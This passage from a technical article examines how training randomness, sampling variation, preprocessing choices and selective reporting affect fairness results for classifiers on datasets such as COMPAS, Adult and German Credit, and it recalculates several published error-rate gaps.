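That range of 12.6 points was the largest among 189 combinations of method and measure. The 16 runs had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so their average was accurate to within about 1.5 points. At the other extreme, a network trained on everyday photographs without bias mitigation varied by less than 0.1 points on the same measure.

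Even modest variation between training runs can reverse a conclusion. One method scored 6.1 percent on a measure of bias in one run, while a run of its baseline scored 7.8 percent. Over all 16 runs, the method averaged 8.7 percent and the baseline 7.4 percent. A researcher who had only those two runs would have reported that the method reduced bias by 1.7 points, when on average it increased bias by 1.3 points. Such a reversal was possible in 14 of 154 comparisons.

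All four datasets in the study contain images. The problem should be much smaller for logistic regression on tabular data, because logistic regression normally has a single best solution, which the program finds to several decimal places. Neural networks trained on tabular data could still be affected, but Qian and colleagues did not test any.

### Self-consistency

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied variation caused by the choice of training sample, holding other sources of randomness fixed where they could. They used COMPAS, Adult, German Credit, the Taiwanese credit data, three Californian tasks from Folktables, and mortgage applications from New York and Texas.

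For each dataset, they set aside a test set and drew 101 bootstrap samples from the training rows. A bootstrap sample is as large as the original training set but drawn with replacement, so some rows appear several times and about 37 percent are left out. They trained one model on each sample and applied all 101 models to everyone in the test set. They repeated the procedure for ten train-test splits, or five for the largest datasets.

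They then calculated each test person's self-consistency, the probability that two models trained on different samples of the same data agree about that person. If B₁ of the B models give a positive prediction and B₀ give a negative one, the estimate is:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / [B × (B − 1)]

Suppose 81 of 101 models approve an applicant and 20 refuse. The applicant's self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 20 × 81)/(101 × 100) = 0.68. It would be 1 if all the models agreed and 0.495 if they split 51 to 50. Because the scale starts near 0.5, a value of 0.68 represents a four-to-one majority. The measure does not use the true label, so all 101 models can agree and be wrong.

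With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which past defendants were in the training data. The pattern was nearly the same for white and non-white defendants. On Adult, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, but predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

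### Ensembles that abstain

An ordinary ensemble decides each case by a majority vote of many models, so a vote of 51 to 50 would settle an applicant's case even though two more models might reverse it. Cooper and colleagues made their ensemble abstain whenever self-consistency fell below a chosen level. They used 0.75, which requires at least 87 of 101 models to agree.

The experiments tested two versions of the ensemble. In simple ensembling, the 101 voters are individual models. In super ensembling, each voter is a majority vote of up to 51 models, which makes the voters more consistent, so the ensemble abstains less often. With random forests on Adult, the individual models were wrong about 17 percent of the time. Of the cases each ensemble decided, simple ensembling was wrong in 8 percent and super ensembling in 14 percent. In the cases where the simple ensemble abstained, the error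 rate would have been close to 40 percent.

The share of people left without a prediction depended heavily on the type of model.

| Simple ensemble abstained on | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, non-white / white | 23.2% / 22.1% | 62.3% / 64.2% | 53.9% / 53.6% |
| Adult, women / men | 1.8% / 4.4% | 18.2% / 37.7% | 11.2% / 28.4% |
| Taiwan, women / men | 2.1% / 2.5% | 56.7% / 59.9% | 24.0% / 28.1% |
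| New York mortgages, non-white / white | 2.0% / 1.9% | 47.1% / 40.9% | 35.6% / 29.3% |

### The argument that baseline unfairness disappears

The ensembles led Cooper and colleagues to a conclusion they had not set out to test. Their argument has four steps:

1. Fairness papers usually judge a method on a few trained models.
2. Models trained on different samples of the same data vary widely.
3. When researchers average over many models, most gaps in error rates between groups are small.
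4. Many reported gains therefore removed a disparity that was not stable to begin with.

The published gaps do look small. On COMPAS, logistic regression had a false positive gap of 2.1 percentage points for individual models, 3.0 for simple ensembling and 1.8 for super ensembling. On Adult, the false negative gap for random forests fell from 6.3 points to 4.1 with simple ensembling and 5.8 with super ensembling. For Hispanic and non-Hispanic mortgage applicants in New York, it rose from 0.4 points to 1.1 and 2.2. (The main text gives 0.7 for the individual models, but this matches the false positive figures in the full results.)

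Cooper and colleagues wrote that "when we account for arbitrariness in practice, most measurements of unfairness vanish." They named Adult as one of two exceptions. The other is probably employment in California, where the published false positive gap between women and men was 6 to 8 points. They still considered reliable fairness violations a real concern but doubted that the usual experiments could identify them.

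### How many models papers use, and how much they vary

Many papers rely on too few models. Qian and colleagues reported that only 11 of 32 papers on fairness in deep learning published between 2016 and 2020 used several training runs. The large comparisons of mitigation methods use more. Chen and colleagues averaged results over 50 splits in their 2022 comparison, so one unlucky baseline model cannot explain the reductions in disparity they found.

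Some types of model vary more than others. On the Taiwanese and mortgage data, predictions from different logistic regressions matched for nearly everyone. Predictions from different decision trees often differed, even when the trees were trained on 244,107 mortgage applications, so more data alone does not solve the problem. The inconsistent models were also less accurate in some cases. On the Taiwanese data, the average decision tree was wrong about 26.8 percent of women, compared with 17.8 percent for logistic regression. A researcher could avoid much of the inconsistency there by choosing a better baseline.

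Disagreement about individuals also does not imply that the gap between groups is unstable. Suppose a group has 500 test members, and each model's decisions for 250 of them are equivalent to independent coin tosses. The number of approvals would have a standard deviation of √(250 × 0.25) = 7.9 people, or only 1.6 points of the group's approval rate. Real disagreements are not independent, because a small change in a model can move many similar people across the cut-off together, so the rate can vary more than this. Cooper and colleagues did find that individual models had very different error rates by group on COMPAS and German Credit. But low self-consistency does not prove such instability, so it has to be measured directly.

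### The denominator behind the small gaps

The weakest step is the claim that average gaps in error rates are small. Cooper and colleagues define the false positive rate in the usual way, as a share of the people whose recorded outcome is negative, but they appear to have calculated their results as shares of the whole group, because each group's false positive and false negative figures add up to its overall error rate. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the figures for non-white defendants are 14.7 and 18.3 percent, and the error rate is 33.0 percent. The usual rates have different denominators and would not add up like this.

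The choice of denominator can hide a large gap. In the loan example from the first section, the lender's false positive rates are 20 percent in group A and 12.5 percent in group B, a gap of 7.5 points. Dividing the same mistakes by all applicants gives 6.7 percent in group A (40 of 600) and 5 percent in group B (20 of 400), a gap of 1.7 points.

Readers can recover the usual rates from the published results, because a group's base rate equals its share of positive predictions, minus its share of false positives, plus its share of false negatives. For non-white defendants, this gives 45.3 − 14.7 + 18.3 = 48.9 percent rearrested and 51.1 percent not rearrested. Their false positive rate is therefore 14.7/51.1, or 29 percent, compared with 21 percent for white defendants. The recovered base rates fit the known data. For the Taiwanese dataset, for instance, they are 21 percent for women and 24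 percent for men.

The table compares the published gaps for individual models with the recalculated ones, in percentage points. The recalculated figures are rounded because the published inputs are rounded too.

| Data, groups and model | False positive gap, published | False positive gap, recalculated | False negative gap, published | False negative gap, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race, logistic regression | 2.1 | 8 | 2.4 | 16 |
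| Adult, sex, random forest | 6.0 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| California income, race, logistic regression | 0.6 | 3 | 0.0 | 6 |
| New York mortgages, race, logistic regression | 0.2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5 |
| California public health insurance, sex, random forest | 0.2 | 1 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Taiwan, sex, random forest | 1.0 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |

Some gaps really are small, including those on the Taiwanese data and the insurance task, so a reported gain in error-rate fairness on those tasks would deserve suspicion. But on COMPAS, the models missed 53 percent of the white defendants who were later rearrested and 37 percent of the non-white ones. On Adult, the correction reverses the direction of the gap. The models missed 46 percent of high-earning women and 37 percent of high-earning men, while the published figures suggest a higher miss rate for men.

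Unstable training cannot explain the largest gap in the table. Logistic regressions on the New York mortgage data gave consistent predictions for about 98 percent of applicants. Of the applications lenders had refused, these models would have approved about 54 percent of those from white applicants and 38 percent of those from non-white applicants. The label records lenders' decisions, so the gap does not show which applicants deserved a loan, but it is large and stable on a standard fairness measure.

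Recalculating the ensembles' results weakens the argument further. The table gives the gaps among the people for whom each ensemble made a prediction.

| Data and model | Gap | Individual models | Simple ensemble | Super ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race, logistic regression | False positive | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| | False negative | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Adult, sex, random forest | False positive | 10 | 4 | 8 |
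| | False negative | 10 | 17 | 10 |
| New York mortgages, ethnicity, random forest | False positive | 7 | 18 | 12 |
| | False negative | 2 | 1 | 4 |

On COMPAS, the equalized odds difference, the larger of the two gaps, rises from about 0.16 for individual models to 0.21 with simple ensembling and 0.18 with super ensembling. On Adult, simple ensembling reduces the share of high-earning men the models miss from 37 to 29 percent, but the share for women stays at about 46 percent.

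Cooper and colleagues found no statistical difference between the groups in German Credit, but this cannot settle the matter because their version contains only 92 women. A test set of 20 to 30 percent would include 18 to 28 women, of whom four to six had bad loans, so a large gap could easily go undetected. They sensibly dropped the code that covers both sexes, but the remaining women are all single and the remaining men are all married or formerly married, so comparing the sexes also compares marital statuses.

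### What ensembling and abstaining change

Individual models can be unfair even when their average gap is zero. Suppose half of the possible models favour group A by 6 points and the other half favour group B by 6 points. The average gap is zero, but a lender uses one model, so its applicants face a 6-point gap whichever model it picks. Cooper and colleagues recognize that there might be no individual model that achieves the average result, and they recommend ensembles partly for this reason. But ensembling is itself an intervention. If it removed a disparity, the unmitigated model would still have been unfair, and the ensemble would be an alternative to the usual mitigation methods.

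Abstaining also changes who is being compared. With decision trees on German Credit, the simple ensemble made a prediction for only 35 percent of applicants. Of these, it approved 99.6 percent of the women and 97.7 percent of the men. The approval rates are nearly equal because the ensemble left out almost everyone it might have refused. On COMPAS, about 39 percent of all white test defendants had been rearrested, but only about 32 percent of those for whom the ensemble of random forests made a prediction.

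Cooper and colleagues defend abstaining by arguing that the models would often have been wrong about these people anyway, and that a person or another process could decide instead. This is reasonable if the alternative is accurate and fair, which they did not test. A court that used the simple ensemble of random forests would have to decide more than half of its cases without a prediction. On Adult, the ensemble would send 28 percent of men and 11 percent of women to the alternative process.

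### Selection rates and racial groups

The argument concerns error rates, but many mitigation methods aim for equal rates of positive predictions, and gaps in those rates did not disappear. On Adult, random forests predicted a high income 20.0 percentage points more often for men than for women. Simple ensembling reduced this gap to 17.1 points, and super ensembling reduced it to 19.0. On COMPAS, the gap in high-risk predictions from logistic regression rose from 14.5 points to 18.7 with simple ensembling and 15.6 with super ensembling.

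Averaging over models is unlikely to remove gaps in demographic parity on these datasets, because the groups' base rates differ. A more accurate model can widen the gaps, because the part that comes from base rates grows with the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt reported gains in demographic parity on these datasets.

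Grouping COMPAS defendants as white or non-white may hide some of the disparity, because the non-white group combines Black defendants with groups that had lower rearrest rates. The effect is probably modest, since the recalculated base rates differ by 10 points between white and non-white defendants, compared with 12 points between white and Black defendants in ProPublica's file.

How people are grouped by race may matter more for income. The gap in true positive rates between white and non-white Californians is 6 points, while Ding and colleagues found a gap of 14.8 points between white and Black people nationally. Differences between California and the rest of the country could also explain part of this discrepancy.

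### Replications and related work

Independent tests of the argument are hard to find. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* is Cooper's dissertation and reprints the study, so its matching figures are not a replication. Cooper and colleagues discuss three related projects, none of which repeats their experiment. Wei-Yin Ko and colleagues found that ensembles of deep networks became fairer, but on different tasks. Falaah Arif Khan and colleagues studied variance and fairness with more types of model and fewer datasets, and did not conclude that variance causes most measured unfairness. Emily Black and colleagues also built ensembles that abstain, but only when the majority prediction is statistically uncertain. With enough models, a 52 percent majority for approval could be statistically significant, and such an ensemble would then approve.

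Cruz and Hardt's experiment on 11,000 models gives indirect evidence. Its income task had too many test rows for sampling error to explain the 0.16 gap between White and Black people that post-processing reduced. But the experiment did not retrain the same model on many bootstrap samples, so it doesn't directly measure how much results vary with the training sample.

### A case where the seed barely mattered

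Randomness in training can also have a negligible effect. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested methods for adjusting predictions of which students would complete their programmes at an Ontario college, using a test set of 42,138 records. One method trains extra logistic regressions with a program that uses random steps, so the researchers ran it with 20 seeds. The results by gender and residency did not change. The largest change anywhere was 0.005, in the false positive rate of 778 students whose age was unknown.

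This is a narrow test, because only the seed of one mitigation method changed while the split and the main prediction model stayed fixed. Logistic regression is also a stable model. The test does show that seed effects are not always large.

A result can be the same in every run and still be unfair. In all 20 runs, the method changed 706 predictions to success, all for international students. The model had already predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students and 75.6 percent of domestic students, so the change widened the gap. The method had treated international students as disadvantaged only because they were the smaller group. Among international students who did not succeed, the share wrongly predicted to succeed rose from 56.3 to 77.3 percent, and these students might miss out on support.

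The same experiment shows why repeating the training with different seeds cannot replace a larger test set. For the 42 test students whose gender was recorded as unknown, the true positive rate was 0.667 with every seed. When McConvey and colleagues resampled the test students instead, the 95 percent interval was 0.44 to 0.88.

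## How preprocessing choices change the result

When a researcher repeats an experiment over many splits and seeds, every run uses the same prepared table. To prepare it, the researcher chose a version of the dataset, filtered the rows, sorted people into groups, selected the input columns, handled missing values, and encoded and scaled the inputs. Two papers that report results on Adult may differ in all of these choices, and any of them can change a model's disparity before any mitigation.

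Published results for the same dataset disagree. *FFB*, a benchmark by Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), collected the accuracies reported in five fairness papers. On Adult the figures differed by up to 0.17, and on German Credit they ranged from 0.69 to 0.78. Han and colleagues blame inconsistent preprocessing and splits, but these are unlikely to be the whole explanation. One of the Adult figures is 0.68, although predicting a low income for everyone would be right about 75 percent of the time. Two of the three German Credit figures are 0.69, slightly worse than approving every borrower. The fairness methods themselves probably lowered these accuracies, so the comparison mixes their effects with those of preprocessing and splits.

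### Undocumented choices

Readers often cannot tell how researchers prepared their data. In their 2024 survey, Simson and colleagues examined 142 papers on fair classification published up to 2021. They counted each use of a dataset in a paper as one experiment, which gave 280 experiments on 36 tabular datasets. For each experiment, they searched the paper, its appendices and any code they could find.

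Half of the 262 experiments that predicted a label from attributes were unclear about which attributes the model used. In 98 of them there was too little information to tell, and in another 34 a knowledgeable reader would have to guess. The label was unclear in 41 experiments and the protected attribute in 23. Source code was available for only 39 percent of all 280 experiments. The researchers also checked papers from 2023, but only to see which datasets and protected attributes those papers used, so documentation may have improved since.

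### Dataset versions and row filters

The Adult dataset alone exists in at least six sizes. Hirzel and Feffer (2023), in *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification*, list the full version, which has 48,842 rows. Han and colleagues use the 45,222 rows that remain after deleting every incomplete one. Friedler and colleagues used only the original training file of 32,561 rows and deleted 2,399 incomplete ones, leaving 30,162.

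Two other sizes look like accidents. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) has 46,443 rows, which is the full dataset minus the 2,399 incomplete rows in the original training file. *Where to Intervene?* has 47,621 rows, which is the full dataset minus the 1,221 incomplete rows in the original test file. The preprocessing in each paper probably removed incomplete rows from only one of the two files.

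Whether a filter matters depends less on how many rows it removes than on which ones:

change in base rate = share of rows removed × (base rate of rows kept − base rate of rows removed)

In COMPAS, two filters that each remove about 14 percent of the 7,214 defendants have very different effects on the overall rearrest rate. ProPublica's usual 30-day filter on screening dates raises the rate by only about half a point, because the defendants it removes were rearrested nearly as often as those it keeps (42 percent compared with 46 percent). Removing the 998 people whom ProPublica included by mistake lowers the rate by about 9 points, because all of them had a new arrest.

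A filter changes the gap between groups only if it affects them differently. The 30-day filter removes 14 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants, and the gap between their rearrest rates grows from 12 to 13 points. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) likewise found that ProPublica's filters changed four fairness measures by less than 0.005. They presented this as a response to earlier researchers, who had noticed that the data preparation removes proportionally more men than women. But they used race as the protected attribute for COMPAS, so their result does not show how the filters affect fairness by sex.

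*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) inserts systematic errors into datasets to find weaknesses in the programs that process them. On Adult and a dataset about employees, selectively removing rows or changing labels lowered a logistic regression's AUROC more than the same amount of missing values did. Both kinds of error distort the relationship between people's attributes and their labels more than missing values do. This part of the study did not measure disparity, and the errors were worse than a researcher would normally make by accident.

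### How researchers divide people into groups

Most COMPAS papers use only two racial groups, although the data have six. Simson and colleagues looked at 69 papers that used the dataset and could reconstruct how 59 of them handled race. Of these, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged groups and one kept all six. These 59 papers used eight procedures, and 53 of them ended up with two groups. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) also uses two groups. It keeps only Black and white defendants and has 5,278 people left.

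The table shows how these choices change ProPublica's unfiltered two-year file. The last column is also the demographic parity difference that a perfect classifier would have.

| Groups compared | Rearrest rates | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants, others dropped | 51% and 39% | 12 |
| Black defendants and everyone else | 51% and 38% | 13 |
| White defendants and everyone else | 39% and 48% | 9 |
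| Highest and lowest of all six groups | 56% and 28% | 27 |

The 27-point gap is based on 18 Native American and 32 Asian defendants, so much of it could be due to chance. This uncertainty is a reason to merge small groups, but merging has a drawback that the usual measures cannot detect.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants: 800 from a majority group, 120 from group C and 80 from group D. A researcher merges C and D into one minority group of 200 and applies a mitigation method that equalizes approval rates between the minority and the majority.

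| | Majority | Group C | Group D | C and D merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved before mitigation | 400 (50%) | 60 (50%) | 20 (25%) | 80 (40%) |
| Approved after mitigation | 400 (50%) | 78 (65%) | 22 (27.5%) | 100 (50%) |

The paper would report that the demographic parity difference fell from 0.10 to zero. But when the groups were measured separately, the gap between the best and worst treated groups grew from 0.25 to 0.375. Group C started with no shortfall relative to the majority, yet it received 18 of the 20 additional approvals. The method could not favour D because it could not distinguish D from C.

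If the researcher had dropped C and D instead, the results would contain no information about them. Simson and colleagues suspect that researchers reduce the data to two groups partly because many methods accept only two and two are easier to benchmark. They recommend keeping small groups and reporting the uncertainty of their results.

Researchers must also choose a cut-off for age. Friedler and colleagues divide German Credit borrowers at 25 because Kamiran and Calders found the most discrimination at this split. Picking the largest of several gaps in a small dataset tends to exaggerate the disparity, since chance partly determines which gap is largest. Papers also differ in how they classify 25-year-olds. Friedler and colleagues describe them as adults, while Han and colleagues' benchmark counts them as young, judging by its group sizes. The 41 borrowers who are exactly 25 make up more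 than a fifth of the 190 aged 25 or under.

### Seven preparations of Bank Marketing

Simson and colleagues tested how much preprocessing choices can change a comparison of models. The nine Bank Marketing papers in their survey prepared the data in seven different ways. They used two of the four available versions of the data and treated age, job or marital status as the protected attribute. The papers that used age grouped it in three different ways, one of which compared clients aged 25 to 59 with everyone younger or older.

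For each preparation, the researchers trained 13 ordinary models, averaged the results over ten splits, and ranked the models by F1 and by fairness. They then used rank correlation to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that the models ranked in the same order under two preparations, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

On average, the rankings by F1 had a correlation of 0.75, while the rankings by equalized odds difference had a correlation of 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model under one preparation was the second-least fair under another. (As in FairGround, the measure as printed is really the equal opportunity difference.)

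The contrast between 0.75 and 0.04 partly results from the test's design. F1 does not depend on the protected attribute, so switching from age to marital status changes it only because the models receive slightly different columns. The same switch changes which groups of people the fairness measure compares, and a model that treats younger and older clients alike won't necessarily treat married and single clients alike. The average of 0.04 therefore includes pairs of preparations that compare different groups, as well as pairs that compare the same groups using differently prepared data.

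Chance probably lowered the correlation too. Han and colleagues trained an unmitigated network on Bank Marketing ten times with different splits and seeds. Its equal opportunity difference by age averaged 6.2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4.9. The most and least fair of Simson and colleagues' 13 models differed by only 10 points on average, so some models could easily change rank from one set of splits to the next. Repeating the ranking with new splits and the same preparation would help measure this effect. If those two rankings had a correlation of only 0.3, chance alone could explain a similar correlation between rankings from different preparations.

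The rankings by demographic parity difference were more stable. Simson and colleagues explain that approval rates are calculated from everyone in the test set, while true positive rates are calculated only from the roughly 12 percent with a positive label. This supports the view that small samples contributed to the instability.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with the fairness methods from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark, ranking them by accuracy and by disparate impact ratio. The fairness rankings were again unstable. This test is more relevant to readers of mitigation papers because it means that the choice of data preparation can determine which method appears best on the Bank Marketing dataset.

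### Individual steps in a pipeline

The dataset version, filters and group definitions determine which people a fairness measure compares. Most other preprocessing changes only what the model learns about those people, so its effect depends on the model and is often small. To measure such effects, Biswas and Rajan collected 37 machine learning pipelines, mostly from the data science website Kaggle, with 69 preprocessing steps in total. The pipelines used the Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and Titanic passenger datasets.

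For each preprocessing step, the researchers trained one model with the step and one without it, then compared their predictions for the same test rows. If adding a step changes the prediction to favourable for 2 percent of women and to unfavourable for 1 percent of men, it shifts demographic parity by 3 percentage points in women's favour. They ran every test ten times.

Balancing the classes had the largest effects. Some methods add synthetic rows with the rarer label, while others delete rows with the more common one. Balancing increased unfairness in three of the four datasets on which Biswas and Rajan compared standard preprocessing steps.

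Balancing the training data can change the gap between groups partly because it works like a change of cut-off. The Adult dataset has about three low earners for every high earner, so training on equal numbers of each roughly triples the odds of a high income that a model assigns to each person. Someone with a predicted chance of 25 percent would move to 50 percent, the usual cut-off. Many more people then receive the positive prediction, and the gap changes unless the rate of positive predictions rises by the same amount in both groups.

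Selecting a subset of columns had the next largest effect. In the most detailed example, a German Credit pipeline gave its model six selected columns and two summary columns that combined information from the whole table. The approval rate was 0.5 points higher for the group coded as women. When the model used all the original columns instead, the rate was 11.7 points higher for the group coded as men. This change is hard to attribute to column selection alone because the pipeline also added the summary columns.

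Biswas and Rajan attribute the 12.2-point shift to the selection step, because it turned 3.6 percent of men and 1.1 percent of women from good risks into bad ones. That difference accounts for only 2.5 points. The rest may have arisen because removing the selection step took away the six selected columns and left the model with only the two summary columns, instead of restoring the original table. The measured effect of a step depends on what replaces it. With 1,000 borrowers in the dataset, chance may also have contributed.

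Adding new columns can reintroduce the protected attribute in another form. One Titanic pipeline extracted titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from passengers' names, which greatly increased the disparity between men and women. Dividing age into bands and merging levels of education also increased disparity in an Adult pipeline. In two other Adult pipelines, manually created columns had little effect.

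### Missing values

Most toolkits and many papers delete incomplete rows, which could be unfair if some groups have more gaps in their records. In Adult, the country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white as for white people. Schelter and colleagues tested whether this affects the results. In 530 runs, they either deleted the incomplete rows or filled the gaps (imputation), and combined each option with reweighing or the disparate impact remover.

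Including the incomplete rows made no significant difference to the disparate impact ratio, probably because they have little effect on the share of high earners (the base rate). Incomplete rows make up 7.4 percent of the file, and 14 percent of them describe high earners, compared with 24 percent of complete rows. Deleting them raises the base rate by 0.074 × (24 − 14), or about 0.7 percentage points. The base rate rises in both racial groups, so the gap between them changes even less.

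Missing values could still matter when there are more of them. In *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025) took complete versions of German Credit, Adult and COMPAS and made half of the data incomplete. They removed values at random, more often for disadvantaged groups, or depending on the value itself. They then either deleted the incomplete training rows or filled the gaps with the most common value, a prediction from the other columns, or values from similar people. They tested four kinds of model on complete rows.

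The treatment of missing values had a statistically significant effect in 13 of the 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and fairness measure. The choice of model was significant in 16 combinations, and the reason the values were missing was significant in only four. Deletion usually gave the smallest disparity, while filling gaps with the most common value or with values from similar people usually gave the largest. Random forests tended to be the fairest models and logistic regression the least fair.

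These counts probably overstate the certainty of the results. The researchers repeatedly split the same three datasets, so their runs were not independent, and they ran many tests. The loss of half the data is also extreme. Bhatti and colleagues chose it partly because an earlier study had found that varying the missing share between 1 and 10 percent did not significantly affect fairness or accuracy. That finding agrees with the result for Adult.

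The earlier *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) recommends filling in missing values rather than deleting incomplete rows, on the grounds that this offers a wider range of trade-offs between fairness and performance. The two recommendations suit different needs. Deletion may produce a fairer model for people with complete records, but a lender must also decide on applicants who leave a question blank. A model that accepts only complete records cannot assess those applicants, and a fairness measure calculated on complete rows does not reflect this failure.

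A small disparity among incomplete rows does not prove that a model treats those people fairly. In Adult, 15 percent of white people with incomplete records had a high income, compared with 10.6 percent of non-white people. The 4.4-point gap is less than half as large as in the whole dataset, but both rates are also much lower than in the whole dataset. Bhatti and colleagues raise the same objection to a 2021 study's conclusion that incomplete rows were fairer because their demographic parity difference was smaller.

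More elaborate cleaning may not solve the problem, because automated cleaning methods in the 2025 stress test were sensitive to even small amounts of systematic error. Researchers using these methods would still need to know why values are missing or wrong.

### Encoding and scaling

Most learning programs accept only numbers, so researchers have to encode categories such as occupation. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. Label encoding numbers the categories, so a clerk might be 1, a farmer 2 and a teacher 3. In a linear model, occupation would then count three times as much for a teacher as for a clerk, although the numbering is arbitrary.

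Biswas and Rajan found that label encoding, which replaces categories with numbers, changed fairness on German Credit and Titanic. The most obvious case was a Titanic pipeline that numbered the 667 different surnames among 891 passengers. One-hot encoding avoids the false order that numbering creates, but it can produce very wide tables. Han and colleagues use 405 input columns for COMPAS and Bhatti and colleagues use 11, so two logistic regressions trained on the same defendants could be very different models.

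The encoding of the protected attribute affects the results of methods that use it. Friedler and colleagues ran the disparate impact remover once with all the racial categories and once with only two, white and non-white. Accuracy was consistently higher with two groups for support vector machines, but hardly changed for most other models. The disparate impact ratio, a measure of fairness, differed less between the two encodings than accuracy did.

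The likely reason is that the disparate impact remover adjusts each attribute until its distribution is the same in every group, and a distribution estimated from a handful of people is unreliable. Merging the groups provides more people for each estimate. The result is reassuring about this one method, but a ratio that compares white people with everyone else would not show a gap between the groups that were merged.

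Scaling puts numerical columns on a common range, and its effect depends almost entirely on the model. Schelter and colleagues ran 216 experiments on Ricci, a small dataset on firefighter promotions. Decision trees gave the same results with and without scaling, but logistic regression often failed without it, classifying less than half the cases correctly.

The program failed because, after each example, it corrected each weight by an amount proportional to the attribute's value. An exam score of 70 therefore moves its weight 70 times as far as a yes-or-no attribute coded as 1, and the weights can keep overshooting. The fairness results of such a model mean little. For example, if it promoted everybody, its demographic parity difference would be zero, and a mitigation method could only make it look worse.

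Biswas and Rajan also found that scaling usually had little effect. But when they applied several scalers to German Credit after balancing the classes and trained XGBoost, the reported effects on demographic parity ranged from 3.6 points in favour of one group to 5.1 points in favour of the other. XGBoost's trees use only the order of the values in a column, so rescaling a column should leave their predictions almost unchanged. Something other than scaling must have caused these shifts, perhaps random variation or a detail of the code. The same doubt applies to effects of a similar size elsewhere in the German Credit results.

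Preparing data before splitting it can also leak information from the test rows into training, for example when a researcher fills gaps with the average of the whole table. Schelter and colleagues criticised both AIF 360 and Friedler and colleagues' benchmark for preparing data before the split. They found no harmful case among the encodings and format changes in either program, because those steps treat each row separately, but adding scaling or imputation at the same point would introduce the leak.

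### Shared defaults

Seven preprocessing steps with three reasonable options each give 3⁷ = 2,187 ways to prepare one dataset. In *Re-Evaluating the Machine Learning Pipeline to Improve Fairness and Reliability*, Simson (2026) points out that researchers often make these decisions without noticing the alternatives. In one of the dissertation's studies, people without technical training helped choose among the options. Their choices generally led to fair and accurate models, and were particularly effective at preventing the removal of small groups.

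A simpler remedy is for all researchers to start from the same prepared version of each dataset. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the AIF 360 versions of COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing for this reason. Hirzel and Feffer offer functions that download 20 datasets with their favourable labels and protected attributes. FairGround provides a standard preparation that researchers can explicitly override.

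Shared defaults also spread any flaw in the preparation to every paper that uses them. The AIF 360 versions, for example, omit all rows with missing values. Friedler and colleagues recommend that researchers report results for more than one preparation when a dataset has several plausible ones.

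## Choosing which result to report

Even after choosing one way to prepare a dataset, a researcher can get dozens of results by varying the seeds, measures, cut-offs, groupings and model settings. A paper has room for only a few of them. If the researcher picks the ones that look good, the paper can report a gain even though the method has no effect.

### The best of several runs

Suppose a mitigation method has a true gain of zero, and its measured gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. The gain averages zero over many seeds, but the best of ten independent seeds shows, on average, a gain of 1.54 standard deviations, or about 0.046. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* happens to report the same figure as the best gain in demographic parity difference among existing methods.

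| Results to choose from | Average best gain, independent results | Average best gain, correlation of 0.5 | Chance that at least one independent result looks significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 22% |
| 50 | 0.067 | 0.048 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 92% |

The last column counts a gain above 0.059 as significant. A single result would exceed this by chance 2.5 percent of the time. Results from the same test rows, or from closely related measures, tend to rise and fall together, so choosing the best of them inflates the gain less than choosing among independent results. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the average best gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Selection also inflates real gains. If the true gain were 0.02, the best of ten independent seeds would show a gain of 0.066 on average.

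Picking the best run can still be sensible, because different seeds may produce models that really differ in fairness, and a lender should prefer the fairer ones. If a third of the variance in the example comes from real differences between models and the rest from the test sample, the best of ten runs would keep about a third of its apparent gain, or 0.015, on new people. The researcher can measure that remaining gain only on test rows that were not used to choose the run.

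### A favourable split

Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, called this problem "discrimination-hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until the result is statistically significant. They trained four kinds of model with a method meant to reduce the demographic parity difference between men and women. They used ten random splits of two datasets, Boston mortgage applications from HMDA and German Credit with its miscoded sex column. The table gives the difference in percentage points, averaged over the ten splits and then on the split where logistic regression did best.

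| Model | Mortgages, average | Mortgages, selected split | German Credit, average | German Credit, selected split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 5.0 |

On the mortgage data, logistic regression had about twice the disparity of the other models on average, yet it looked fairest on the selected split. By showing a regulator only that split, a company could make logistic regression pass for its fairest model.

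The German Credit result is less informative about the models. Their average gaps differ by only 1.1 points, so there is little reason to call any of them the least fair. A very small gap on one split is also unsurprising. If logistic regression had no true gap and its measured gaps averaged 9.2 points in size, the smallest gap across ten splits would average about 1.3 points.

The choice of test population can also make a model look fairer than it is. Black and colleagues trained and tested models on mortgage data from one Boston county, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. They did the same with income data from California and Tennessee. All eight disparities were larger in the new location. For logistic regression on the mortgage data, the disparity rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points.

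### Settings chosen on the test rows

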